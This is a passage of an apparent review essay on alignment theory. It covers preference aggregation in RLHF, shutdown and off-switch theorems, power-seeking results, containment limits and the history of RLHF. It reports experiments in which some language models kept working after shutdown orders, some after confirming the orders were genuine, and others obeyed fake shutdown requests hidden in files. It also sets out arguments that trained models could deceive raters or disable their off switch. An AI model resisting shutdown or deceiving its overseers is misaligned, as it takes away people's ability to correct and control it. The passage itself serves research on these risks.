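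Comparisons also leave out how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and learns from its mostly well-off users. Few of them want to hear about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less.

Suppose 20 percent of students value the grant information at 1 and the alternative at 0, while the other 80 percent value the grant information at 0 and the alternative at 0.1. If they choose by noisy rationality with β = 5, the first group picks the grant information 99 percent of the time and the second group picks it 38 percent of the time. Overall, students pick it about half the time, so the reward model scores the two about equally, even though students on average value the grant information at 0.20 and the alternative at 0.08.

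Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how bad this can get. They define distortion as the best achievable average value divided by the average value a method achieves, in the worst case. If each person provides one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

which is about 2.5 when β is 5. For RLHF without a penalty for drifting from the original model, they could guarantee only the square of this, about 6.4. With the penalty, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β. Their example of this depends on annotators mostly comparing answers that the original model almost never gives, and they don't know whether it also happens when the two match.

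Nash learning from human feedback reaches the lower limit exactly. It uses no scores and trains a policy whose answers would win at least half the time, on average, against those of any other policy. In the original bakery example, the policy gives each answer a third of the time. With Mishra's percentages, it encourages the user half the time, warns her 40 percent of the time and asks about her savings 10 percent of the time. The reward model would always score the warning highest.

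### Ways round the conflict

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) explain in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that, for voting rules that use only rankings, the usual response to Arrow's theorem is to weaken its independence condition. Several rules then become possible, and someone has to choose one. In their example with 23 voters and three options, three well-known rules each produce a different winner. RLHF already involves such a choice implicitly, so they propose making it explicit. A jury would rank the answers, and a stated voting rule would combine the rankings before developers train the reward model.

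Arrow's theorem also no longer applies if the rule can use the strength of people's preferences, as Eckersley noted. Ordinary comparisons omit that information, so developers would have to collect it. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons from each annotator are enough to identify the types of people in the population. How long someone takes to choose may also be informative.

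But people who can report how strongly they feel can also exaggerate. If one annotator thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10 and two others give it 6, the average is 5. If the first annotator reports 0 instead, the average drops to 4, which is closer to the score she wants. Conitzer and colleagues point out that taking the median prevents this, since it stays at 6 either way.

Developers can also avoid choosing a single answer by training a reward model for each group of annotators, adapting a model to each user, or having the chatbot present several views. Mishra also favoured models built for particular groups. These approaches work well for the bakery question, where the user bears most of the consequences, but people who disagree about whether a chatbot should explain how to make a weapon can't all have their way by using separate chatbots. Halpern and colleagues add that personalised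 models may reinforce what users already believe.

Habib, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Mission Impossible*, argue that no single policy can satisfy groups with conflicting moral judgments. Their formal premise, that two groups disagree about some action, is too weak to prove this. For example, diners who disagree about beef may all accept lentils. The conclusion holds only if there is a situation in which no action is acceptable to everyone, and then it follows almost by definition. Their practical advice is more useful. It includes letting annotators mark answers as acceptable or veto them, and testing how a model treats minorities.

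The philosophers Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling propose aligning AI with principles that come out of a fair process, so that people needn't agree on values. Großmann finds this more plausible than a single correct set of values, but replies in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) that the proposal only moves the problem to defining a fair process. Companies that train models on written constitutions face that problem when they decide whose principles to include. Still, agreeing on a procedure may be easier than agreeing on an outcome, since people often accept the result of an election they lost.

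### Little change in how companies train

Arrow's theorem has mainly given alignment researchers a vocabulary and a way of testing methods. The five theorems in Halpern and colleagues' survey, none of them Arrow's, concern Borda count, near-copies, unanimity and distortion, and they describe RLHF much more precisely than his does. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) still describes standard RLHF as not directly addressing how to combine preferences. It is also hard to find a company that changed a released model because of a voting theorem. Nash learning is the best candidate for a practical effect, since several recent training methods share its approach.

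Eckersley's paper has had even less influence on training, where reward models still usually give each answer one number. Großmann cites it for the claim that no single objective can satisfy every reasonable requirement, and describes its theorems as results from social choice, although Eckersley had set aside the most famous result in that field.

Siththaranjan and colleagues' method, which estimates a range of possible scores for each answer, is probably the closest thing to the uncertain objective he wanted. They tried it on data in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, with no labels showing which was which. The method detected the conflict, and when they penalised answers with widely spread scores, the reward model preferred answers produced by jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safety training) much less often.

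## What became of the negative results on shutdown, power-seeking and containment?

Several of the older negative results cast doubt on whether people could switch off an AI system that ended up with the wrong goal. They concern agents that resist shutdown, agents that gather power, and programs that nobody can reliably contain. Critics have mostly accepted the proofs and argued about whether real systems meet the premises.

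### Utility indifference

Soares and colleagues imagined an agent with a shutdown button and looked for a utility function that meets five requirements:

1. The agent shuts down when somebody presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent people from pressing it.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get somebody else to.
4. Any new agents it builds also obey the button.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

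The obvious design gives the agent a fixed amount of utility for shutting down on command. If that amount is less than the agent expects from continuing to run, it has a reason to keep people from pressing the shutdown button. If the amount is more, it has a reason to get the button pressed, perhaps by doing something alarming. No fixed amount stays right for long, because the utility the agent expects from continuing can change. It would rise, for example, if the agent won the lottery.

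Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, suggested making the agent not care either way. He imagined an AI housed with explosives and a person holding the detonator. An AI that is indifferent to the explosion has no reason to tamper with the detonator or the person. In the version that Soares and colleagues studied, the agent gets its normal utility if nobody presses the button. If somebody does, it gets the utility of shutting down plus a correction:

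correction = (normal utility it expects if nobody presses) − (shutdown utility it expects if somebody does)

The agent now expects the same value whether or not the shutdown button is pressed, whatever it does beforehand. It shuts down on command, and it won't give up even a tiny amount of normal utility to change the chance of a press.

The same balance makes it fail the fourth requirement. Suppose the agent is writing software for construction machinery, and a minute's extra work would make the machinery obey the button too. The agent won't do the extra work, because although runaway machinery would score terribly under the shutdown utility, the correction compensates the agent for exactly that loss.

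In the other, stranger failure, the agent arranges for its own button to be pressed after bad luck. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches the toss, it expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then goes unpressed only after heads, so the agent's expected normal utility without a press is 10, and the correction makes a press worth 10 too. The agent therefore builds the arm, which breaks the third requirement. An agent that couldn't reach its own button might do something destructive after bad luck so that people would press it.

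Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical events might fix the problem with the coin. They were less hopeful about fixing the problem with the machinery, because the fourth and fifth requirements conflict. An agent that behaves exactly as normal until somebody presses the button won't use any resources to prepare for the press.

*Human Control* (2023), by Carey and Tom Everitt, proves that utility indifference works under certain conditions. One is that the agent can still obey a shutdown order later, whatever it did earlier. This condition rules out the machinery problem by assumption, and the paper lists as a remaining weakness that the agent may build disobedient subagents.

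### Interruptions the agent doesn't learn from

A narrower version of the shutdown problem had a positive answer by 2016. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong describe a warehouse robot that earns 1 for carrying in a box from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors. It rains half the time, and when it does, an operator has to shut the robot down and bring it in. Counting only these rewards, an attempt to fetch a box is worth 0.5 on average, so the shutdowns unintentionally teach the robot to stay indoors.

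Their solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's behaviour, not as a fact about the warehouse. Some learning algorithms then aren't affected by interruptions, even without modification. Q-learning, for example, values an action by the best thing the agent could do next, even if the agent does something else, so a forced stop doesn't lower the estimate. Another algorithm, Sarsa, uses the action the agent actually takes next, so it learns to avoid interruptions, but a simple modification prevents this. Orseau and Armstrong also proved that an ideal learner, too demanding for any computer to run, can be made safely interruptible. They offered this as a counterexample to the claim that a superintelligent agent would have to resist shutdown.

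The result for Q-learning assumes a finite world where the agent can reach any situation from any other and tries every action infinitely often. Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the reward function is correct. None of these assumptions holds for a language model in use. The training algorithms also differ. Developers commonly use policy-gradient methods for RLHF, and *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, classes those methods with Sarsa as unsafe without modification.

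The bigger difference is that a language model has read a great deal about off switches before anyone interrupts it. Safe interruptibility only stops an agent learning from past interruptions to avoid future ones.

### When it pays to defer

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead models a robot whose goal is to do what is best for a particular person, but which is uncertain exactly what that is. It can carry out a plan immediately, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait for the person to decide whether to switch the robot off.

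Suppose the plan is worth 40 to the person if it is good and −60 if it is bad, and switching off is worth 0. The person can tell whether the plan is good or bad, but may still make the wrong decision.

| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting, if the person never errs | Waiting is better if the person errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 15 | 30 | 33% of the time |
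| 95% | 35 | 38 | 7% of the time |
| 100% | 40 | 40 | Never better |

In the first row, acting at once is worth 0.75 × 40 − 0.25 × 60 = 15. If the person judges perfectly, they allow the good plans and stop the bad ones, so waiting is worth 0.75 × 40 = 30. If they err with probability e on good and bad plans alike, waiting is worth 30 − 45e, which falls to 15 when e is one third.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that when the person is rational, waiting is never worse for the robot than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the plan could be good or bad. A robot that is certain whether the plan is good gains nothing by waiting, and it will bypass anyone who might make a mistake. They don't think bypassing a person is always wrong, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

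Carey replied that the proof holds only if the robot has the right kind of uncertainty. In his simplest game, a safe action is worth 1 to the person, and a risky one is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, and the person knows which. One robot in ten has a sign error in its program, so it thinks the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so this robot takes the risky action whatever the person says, and if she orders it to shut down, it treats the order as one of her occasional mistakes. She therefore loses 50 in 5 percent of all games, which lowers her average by 2.5. She can never gain more than 2 in a game, so she does worse on average than if she had never switched the robot on. Carey points out that a wrong prior, meaning wrong initial beliefs about what the person wants, would cause the same problem.

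If the programmers hard-code obedience to the shutdown order, the person can average 0.9 by always recommending the safe action and then ordering a shutdown if the robot ignores her. But this fails again if the robot can avoid the situations in which the button works. Carey's objection seems right, because people want an off switch in case some other part of the design goes wrong.

Deference can also fail when the robot has no errors and the person is perfectly rational. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the person knows everything the robot knows. In its example, a person wants to delete some files. Only she knows which of two operating system versions her computer runs, and only the AI knows which version the deletion code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code has a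 payoff of 0.

| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old version | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs the new version | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks first, the person does best by approving the code only when her computer runs the new version, which gives an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the AI runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So an AI that completely shares the person's goal will sometimes act without asking her, because old code can't do much harm and only the AI knows the code is old.

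If either the person or the AI knows everything the other knows, that one can safely make all the decisions. But Garber and colleagues found cases where telling the person more makes the AI defer less. Letting the two exchange a limited amount of information can have the same effect.

### Thornley's theorems and the search for a way out

The theorems of Soares and colleagues apply to agents that maximise expected utility. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proved three theorems that cover a wider class of agents. Roughly, the first is that an agent that prefers its shutdown button unpressed will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers it pressed will try to cause a press. The second is that an agent with enough preferences to be useful will often have a preference about the button too. The third is that a patient agent will sacrifice other things it values to get the outcome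 it prefers for the button.

Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, and it would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today. Any useful agent should be at least this patient. If a shutdown is due tomorrow, the agent will give up today's 50 facts to prevent the shutdown and discover 101 tomorrow. More patient agents will give up more to prevent shutdown, so Thornley sees a trade-off between being useful and being easy to shut down.

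He intended the theorems as a guide to solutions, since an agent that leaves the button alone must violate at least one of their conditions. He was sceptical of simply training an agent to dislike interfering with the button. An agent could interfere in many ways, such as making threats, giving misleading arguments or creating copies of itself that ignore the button, and it might learn to avoid only the ways that appeared in training. Its dislike might also be too weak to stop it from interfering when it had an unusually good opportunity.

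Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the theorems leave out how a request to shut down can change what an agent prefers. His dog prefers eating something disgusting to not eating it, but drops it when told to. An agent might likewise prefer to keep running in general, but prefer to stop once somebody has asked. The request is evidence that continuing would be harmful, as in the off-switch game, and an agent that cares about people's wishes won't be indifferent to defying one. But Thornley's first theorem assumes that the agent doesn't intrinsically care whether it has interfered with the shutdown button.

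Thorstad's dog example is a fair objection to anyone who concludes from the theorems alone that shutdown will be hard. But it doesn't answer Thornley's engineering question of how to be confident that an agent has the dog's preferences. Carey's faulty robot also received the request but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

Most recent proposals drop one of the premises:

- **Incomplete preferences.** Thornley's own approach is to train agents that have no preference between a shorter and a longer run, only between runs of the same length. Small agents have learned this in grid worlds. Thorstad objects to the cost: if pressing a button prolongs a game and makes more coins available, such an agent still chooses the short game half the time, however many coins it misses.
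- **Wanting to stop.** Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose giving an AI shutdown as its only final goal. This gives up the third requirement of Soares and colleagues. Goldstein and Robinson argue that they can deal with the obvious danger, that the AI will manipulate people into switching it off.
- **Changing the goal.** *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to modify any goal so that an agent accepts shutdown. It meets four of the five requirements, and an extension deals with the fourth on the list, about new agents, which utility indifference failed.
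- **Designing the game.** Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, let an AI choose between acting and asking while a person chooses between trusting and overseeing. They prove that if acting more independently benefits the AI, it can't make the person worse off.

The guarantee in *The Oversight Game* requires the two players' incentives to fit together in a particular way. Overman and Bayati treat this as a specification that a designer meets by setting the penalties for asking and for unsafe actions, and they don't claim that it holds naturally. They also trained two 30-billion-parameter language models, one in each role, on tasks such as controlling a smart lock, and safety violations fell. But in their game the person can't intervene unless the AI asks, so oversight depends on training it to ask.

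The two lines of theory have started to merge. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the shutdown problem as a special case of an assistance game, the wider framework that the off-switch game comes from. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that a robot must be uncertain about a person's preferences when that person isn't fully rational. If it learns those preferences with a model that can't represent uncertainty, it may disable its own off switch.

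### What language models do when told to stop

Researchers can now test some of this directly. In the best-known experiment, which Thorstad describes, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Three of the most capable models usually found a way to keep solving problems. An explicit instruction to allow the shutdown nearly eliminated this behaviour in two of the three, but not in Grok 4.

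The dispute is about whether the models were resisting shutdown or were confused. They had a task to finish and no reason to think the shutdown mattered. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that the behaviour disappeared from three leading models when the instructions also explained how to comply. It also disappeared when the models learned that they were being shut down to be replaced by a more capable system, which is hard to reconcile with a drive for self-preservation. Thorstad adds that continuing the task would have caused no harm, so the experiment provides little evidence about how models would respond to shutdown in an emergency.

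Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, tried to remove the confusion in *ShutdownMod* (2026). They inserted shutdown requests at various points in recordings of coding work and gave seven models a way to check each request's digital signature. Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply 0.8 percent of the time on one set of tasks, 3.6 percent on another and 1.4 percent in recorded sessions with real developers.

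Most of the rates were higher without the signature check. On the second set of tasks, the rate for Anthropic's Fable 5 rose from 0 to 23 percent. Some of this may have been reasonable caution, because a plain-text request could be a forgery. Biyani and colleagues also hid 32 fake shutdown requests in files that the models read. Fable 5 obeyed one of them, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, which rarely ignored genuine requests, obeyed 26.

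Caution doesn't explain all of the failures, since about 61 percent of those in the developer sessions came after the model had checked the signature and found it valid. The stated reason was often that the task came first or was nearly finished, and one model treated a warning about its budget as a reason to hurry. These explanations may not reveal what caused the behaviour, but they resemble the theorists' argument that an agent trying to finish a job has a reason to stay switched on.

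The low rates show that ordinary training can make models stop most of the time when told to, without anyone finding a utility function that meets the five requirements. But the variation between settings is less reassuring. The open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B ignored 0.9 percent of requests on one set of coding tasks and 11.7 percent on another, the kind of patchy generalisation that Thornley warned about.

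### Power-seeking and randomly drawn goals

The shutdown theorems start from an agent with given preferences, whereas Turner and colleagues, in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, considered all the goals an agent could have. They defined power, roughly, as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and showed that for most reward functions the optimal policy keeps options open.

The argument relies on symmetry. Suppose a robot can end up in one of four places and stay there forever: switched off, or in room A, B or C. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to these places, and "off" gets the highest reward in only 6 of them. A robot that cares enough about the future will therefore avoid shutdown in the other 18. With 99 rooms, it would avoid shutdown in 99 percent of the assignments.

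This is because swapping the rewards of "off" and room A turns any reward function that makes "off" the best place into an equally legitimate one that makes room A the best place. Each additional room allows another swap. The general theorem extends this to sets of futures. If the futures available after one action include a copy of those available after another, the first action is optimal for at least as many of the rearranged reward functions as the second.

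The proof doesn't show that training picks a reward function at random or produces an optimal policy. In 2022, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli weakened the optimality assumption by showing that similar results hold for many decision-makers that aren't optimal, if changing their goals can redirect them toward a wide enough range of outcomes. How training picks goals remained an open question.

Krakovna and János Kramár addressed it in 2023. They assumed that an agent learns a reward function that fits its training, and that all such functions are equally likely. Training doesn't constrain the rewards in a new situation, so the swapping argument applies again and the agent will probably avoid shutdown.

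Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood. Someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes won't steal an unattended albino snake, even if they have never seen one before and stealing it is one of their many options. Neural networks also learn general features such as theft and apply them to new cases, though imperfectly. If they didn't, language models would be useless for requests that weren't in their training data.

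Turner himself raised a more fundamental objection in a 2022 essay, *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*. He argued that reward in training strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action, rather than giving the agent a goal. The trained agent may not pursue reward, or anything else that a reward function would describe. On this view, a theorem about optimal policies for a reward function is not about the agents that training produces, which explains why he came to call his results practically irrelevant.

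In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow granted the assumption that an agent's desires are chosen at random. He found that such agents, if rational, are biased towards leaving less to chance, keeping their present desires, and making choices that offer more choices later. He didn't find a similar bias towards other commonly cited instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources. He concluded that the biases he found give at best weak support to predictions of catastrophe.

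Christian Tarsney's *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025) partly defends the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals. Tarsney agrees with the claim, but argues that we often can't tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what it wants. One agent might gain more power from money, and another from a laboratory. The claim may therefore predict little about ordinary choices. It predicts more about an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, since that much power would help with almost any goal.

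Trained language models don't look much like optimal policies for randomly drawn rewards. They learn first from human writing, which favours some goals heavily over others, and developers then train them towards particular kinds of behaviour. The theorem therefore gives no estimate of how often they will seek power. Their training doesn't guarantee that they won't, because people also value money and influence, and much of what they write is about getting them. Researchers still have to measure what models do, and the symmetry argument can't help with that.

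### Containment and the halting problem

Alfonseca and colleagues considered a more drastic safeguard, a program that examines an AI before it runs and blocks it if it would harm anyone. They proved that no such program can be right about every possible AI.

The proof relies on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program halts or runs forever. Suppose someone had a perfect harm checker. To find out whether program P halts on input x, they could write a new program that first runs P on x in a sealed simulation and then does something harmful. The new program would cause harm if and only if P halts on x, so the checker would solve the halting problem. Since that is impossible, a perfect harm checker can't exist.

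Henry Rice had proved a much broader result in 1953. No procedure can decide, for every program, whether what it computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Harmlessness and alignment are two such properties.

The standard reply is that engineers only need to check the program they intend to run, and they can write it so that checking is possible. For instance, if every loop in a program has a fixed maximum number of repetitions, the program always halts, and anyone can verify this by reading the code. The theorem also allows a checker that rejects any program it can't prove harmless. Such a checker will reject some harmless programs but never accept a harmful one.

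The reply works well for software that people write line by line. It is harder to apply to a neural network, because training produces billions of numbers that nobody chose to be easy to check. The difficulty comes from the effort and knowledge that checking requires, and has little to do with the halting problem.

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, restates the problem in a form closer to modern systems. She asks for a checker with three properties:

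- **Soundness:** it never certifies a misaligned system.
- **Completeness:** it never rejects an aligned one.
- **Tractability:** it finishes in a reasonable time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size.

She argues that if alignment means behaving correctly on an unlimited range of inputs, a checker can have any two of the three properties but not all of them. Exact solvers are sound and complete for some properties of small networks, but can take exponentially long. Faster tools are sound on a limited range of inputs. A checker that approves everything is fast and complete, but it is useless because it also approves misaligned systems.

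Agarwal acknowledges that Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to today's language models, because they have a fixed context length and finite numerical precision. For these models she relies on a result that verifying properties of neural networks is NP-hard, which means no fast method works in every case unless P = NP. Some networks may still be easy to verify, and developers could try to build those.

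Her other argument is that a fast checker can try only a limited number of inputs, so an aligned system and a misaligned one may give the same answers to all of them. Her example is a system that answers "yes" if its input, a number between 0 and 1, exceeds a threshold. It counts as aligned if it answers "yes" to at least 95 percent of inputs, so the threshold must be at most 0.05. Tests at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 can't distinguish a threshold of 0.04 from one of 0.06.

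But a single test at 0.05 would distinguish them. Her general bound avoids this problem by letting an opponent choose the required threshold after seeing where the tests are. A checker that can read the system's code can look up the threshold instead of testing for it. The argument therefore applies to testing from outside, and a method that examines a network's internal workings could avoid the bound, if anyone can make such a method reliable.

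In their survey of impossibility results, Brcic and Yampolskiy rated how firmly each one had been established. Their verdicts on the results about control are mixed:

| Claim | Proven? | Their caveat |
|---|---|---|
| AI can't be contained | Yes | None |
| AI can't be controlled | Yes, but not rigorously | Holds under degenerate conditions |
| Superhuman AI can't be predicted | Yes, but not rigorously | Unclear what counts as superhuman |
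| AI can't be interrupted | No | Shown only under limited assumptions; still open |

The ratings are about proofs, and they are a poor guide to which results should worry an engineer. Containment gets an unqualified "yes", although its main premise is that the checker must be right about every possible program, which nobody building a real system has to accept. Interruption gets a "no", but it is the only one of the four for which researchers now have thousands of test results from working models. Some of those models kept going after they had confirmed that the order to stop was genuine.

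## Which constructive proposals became standard practice?

Language models usually stop when told to because developers have trained them to do what people ask. Learning from human preferences is the most widely adopted of the nine constructive proposals, and much of this training developed from it. Iterated amplification, recursive reward modelling and circuits interpretability also survive, though in substantially changed forms.

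### Nine hundred comparisons for a backflip

Christiano and colleagues wanted to train agents on tasks where a person can recognise good behaviour but can't demonstrate it or define it in a formula. They also wanted non-experts to be able to do the teaching without spending much time on it. *Learning from human preferences*, OpenAI's 2017 announcement of the work, gave safety as the motive, arguing that people should stop writing goals by hand because getting a complex goal slightly wrong can lead to dangerous behaviour.

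In Christiano and colleagues' method, a person watches two video clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one. The person can also call a tie or decline to compare. A neural network learns to give each moment a reward, so that the rewards predict these choices. The rewards in each clip are added up to give its score, and the difference between the two scores determines the chance that the person prefers the first clip, using the same formula as InstructGPT's reward model. If the first clip scores 3 and the second 2, that chance is 73 percent. Chess ratings predict results in the same way, from the difference between two players' ratings. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10 percent of the time, because people make slips even when one clip is obviously better. This lowers the 73 percent to 71 and means that no prediction can exceed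 95 percent. While the network learns from the comparisons, reinforcement learning trains the agent on the network's rewards, and the person compares new clips of the agent's latest behaviour.

On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained on 700 comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the real reward. Results were mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each. In Q*bert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, it did better than the same kind of agent trained on the real score, because random driving rarely overtakes a car and people rewarded the agent for getting closer to the car in front.

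The best-known result in "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) is a one-legged simulated robot that learned to do backflips without a hand-written reward function. It learned from 900 human comparisons of short video clips, which took less than an hour to make. For the Atari games, 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage and computing cost $25, so the cost of human feedback was no longer the obstacle it had been.

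When the researchers collected all their comparisons at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and it repeated the same rally forever. They concluded that people need to give feedback throughout training.

### From games to chatbots

Two years later, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to GPT-2. Training on 5,000 comparisons was enough to make the model's stories more cheerful or more vivid, and people preferred them to the original model's text at least 86 percent of the time.

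The models did less well at summarization. After training on 60,000 comparisons, they became what Ziegler and colleagues called "smart copiers", which copied whole sentences from the article and skipped irrelevant openings. Raters preferred these summaries to human-written ones, but not to the article's first three sentences. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, and some raters apparently treated it as a quick sign of accuracy. When choosing the best of four summaries, raters agreed with the researchers 46 percent of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another about 60 percent.

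Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, put much of their effort into the raters. The researchers gave them detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and kept checking their work. When choosing between two summaries, the raters agreed with the researchers 77 percent of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. A model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on this feedback, wrote summaries that people preferred to the human-written ones 61 percent of the time. For a model ten times its size that was trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43 percent. Greater length accounted for only about five percentage points of the feedback models' scores.

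The method changed in several ways between 2017 and InstructGPT. Stiennon and colleagues gathered comparisons in large batches instead of continuously, and Ouyang and colleagues took most of theirs from models that hadn't yet been through reinforcement learning. The KL penalty partly compensates by keeping the model's answers close to the kind the reward model was trained on. Both teams also stopped allowing for random errors by raters, which left the simpler assumptions about raters that later researchers criticised.

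People preferred the answers of even the smallest InstructGPT model to those of the full-sized GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, people preferred InstructGPT's answers 85 percent of the time, or 71 percent when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. The reinforcement learning took less than 2 percent as much computation as pretraining GPT-3.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback was probably adopted more for its low cost than for its safety benefits. Ouyang and colleagues warned that developers might not adopt a technique with a high "alignment tax", one that makes the model worse at other things. Their first attempt lowered scores on several standard tests, and they recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary pretraining text back in. This gave them a better product for little extra money, so even a company with no interest in alignment would have had good reason to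 copy the method.

### Who does the judging in 2026

*An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) describes how the recipe has changed since then. In 2024 most open models used direct preference optimisation, which is much cheaper and which Lambert credits with at least 80 percent of the final performance. Attention moved in 2025 to rewards that a program can check, and in 2026 to training agents over many steps. He thinks human preferences "haven't gone away" but change slowly and no longer get most of the industry's attention.

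Lambert classes checkable rewards as exact and human-preference rewards as a proxy. Calling checkable rewards exact is fair for the answer to a maths problem but too generous for code, where a model can pass the tests by cheating. No program can check whether an explanation of the moon landing suits a six-year-old. In his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert calls preference data hard to replace because nobody can write down precisely what people want from an answer.

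The preferences used in training increasingly come from AI feedback, in which a language model compares answers in place of a person. The statistical overview *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that this can match human feedback on summaries and dialogue at a much lower cost. Any bias in the judging model passes into the trained model, so statisticians are working on ways to correct a large number of AI judgements with a small number of human ones.

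*Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe from September, shows how indirect the human contribution has become. Its RLHF stage uses the prompts from a public dataset of human preferences, but not the preferences themselves. Instead, an existing reward model scores every answer, with a penalty for long ones. The alignment tax also reappeared when training on the unfiltered prompts made the model noticeably worse at coding.

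Anthropic's Constitutional AI, published in 2022, bases AI feedback on written principles. In the first stage, the model answers a request meant to provoke a harmful response, criticises its answer against one of the principles, rewrites it, and then trains on the rewritten version. In the second stage, a model compares pairs of answers according to the principles. Its choices replace human ratings of harmlessness, while people still rate helpfulness.

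In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a long document that explains the reasons behind them, hoping that a model that understands the reasons will apply the principles better in new situations. A few absolute prohibitions remain. Claude uses the document to write practice conversations and rank possible answers, and Anthropic trains later versions on the results.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) examines what human raters used to contribute and who or what contributes it now. The constitution's writers choose the principles, and the judging model interprets words such as "harmful" based on the enormous amount of human usage in its pretraining text. An outside group chosen to represent the public could write the principles instead of the company. That would be hard to arrange if the principles existed only in the habits of forty contractors.

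Developers now try to influence a model's behaviour at nearly every stage. OpenAI says GPT-5.6's training data includes material from human trainers, and it attributes GPT-6 Astra's better alignment to changes ranging from the pretraining data to how answers are graded during reinforcement learning. It is hard to say how much of a current model's good behaviour is due to RLHF in the original sense.

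### What RLHF leaves unsolved

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) achieved most of what "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) proposed. People can now train a system to behave in ways they can recognise but not define, though critics say this was never the hard part of alignment.

Their first objection is that raters reward whatever looks good to them. The smart copiers were a harmless case because anyone could see what they were doing. On a task that people can't judge, such as finding every security hole in a large program, a model can earn approval with work that only looks sound. In 2023 Stephen Casper and colleagues classed this as a fundamental limitation of RLHF, unlike the many that better engineering could fix.

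The second objection is that good behaviour in training doesn't reveal why the model behaves well. Ajeya Cotra argued in 2022 that a sufficiently capable model trained on human feedback would probably learn to do whatever gets a high rating, even if that means deceiving the raters. More feedback wouldn't necessarily help, since it might only teach the model which deceptions people catch.

The inventors largely agree. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their approach doesn't directly face the problems that arise only with superhuman systems. They also wrote that InstructGPT's greatest limitation was perhaps that it usually followed instructions even when the result could be harmful. When told to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3. Later training taught models to refuse such requests, though raters can easily judge refusals too. In 2023, Christiano defended the work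 by arguing that researchers need to try the simple method before they can make progress on the problems it leaves.

RLHF's flaws alone don't establish the critics' conclusion, which also depends on how training affects a model's goals. Nobody can yet observe that reliably. Lambert holds that RLHF has mostly drawn out abilities the model already had from pretraining. If so, it may also draw on the ordinary decency in human writing, which would make the deceptive model Cotra describes less likely. But the same writing also contains deceptive behaviour.

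### Amplification, or a team made of copies

Several of the people behind the 2017 paper saw early on that human judgement would run out. In Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, the examples are tasks like designing a city's transit system, where one person can't take in all the relevant information and the real results arrive a decade later. They proposed giving the person assistants, each a copy of the model in training. Four processes run at the same time:

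1. A person takes a question, splits it into easier ones, puts those to copies of the model one after another, and combines their answers.
2. A second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers.
3. This imitator, working with copies of the main model, answers a large number of new questions.
4. The main model trains on those answers, so that it learns to give in one step what the whole team produced in several.

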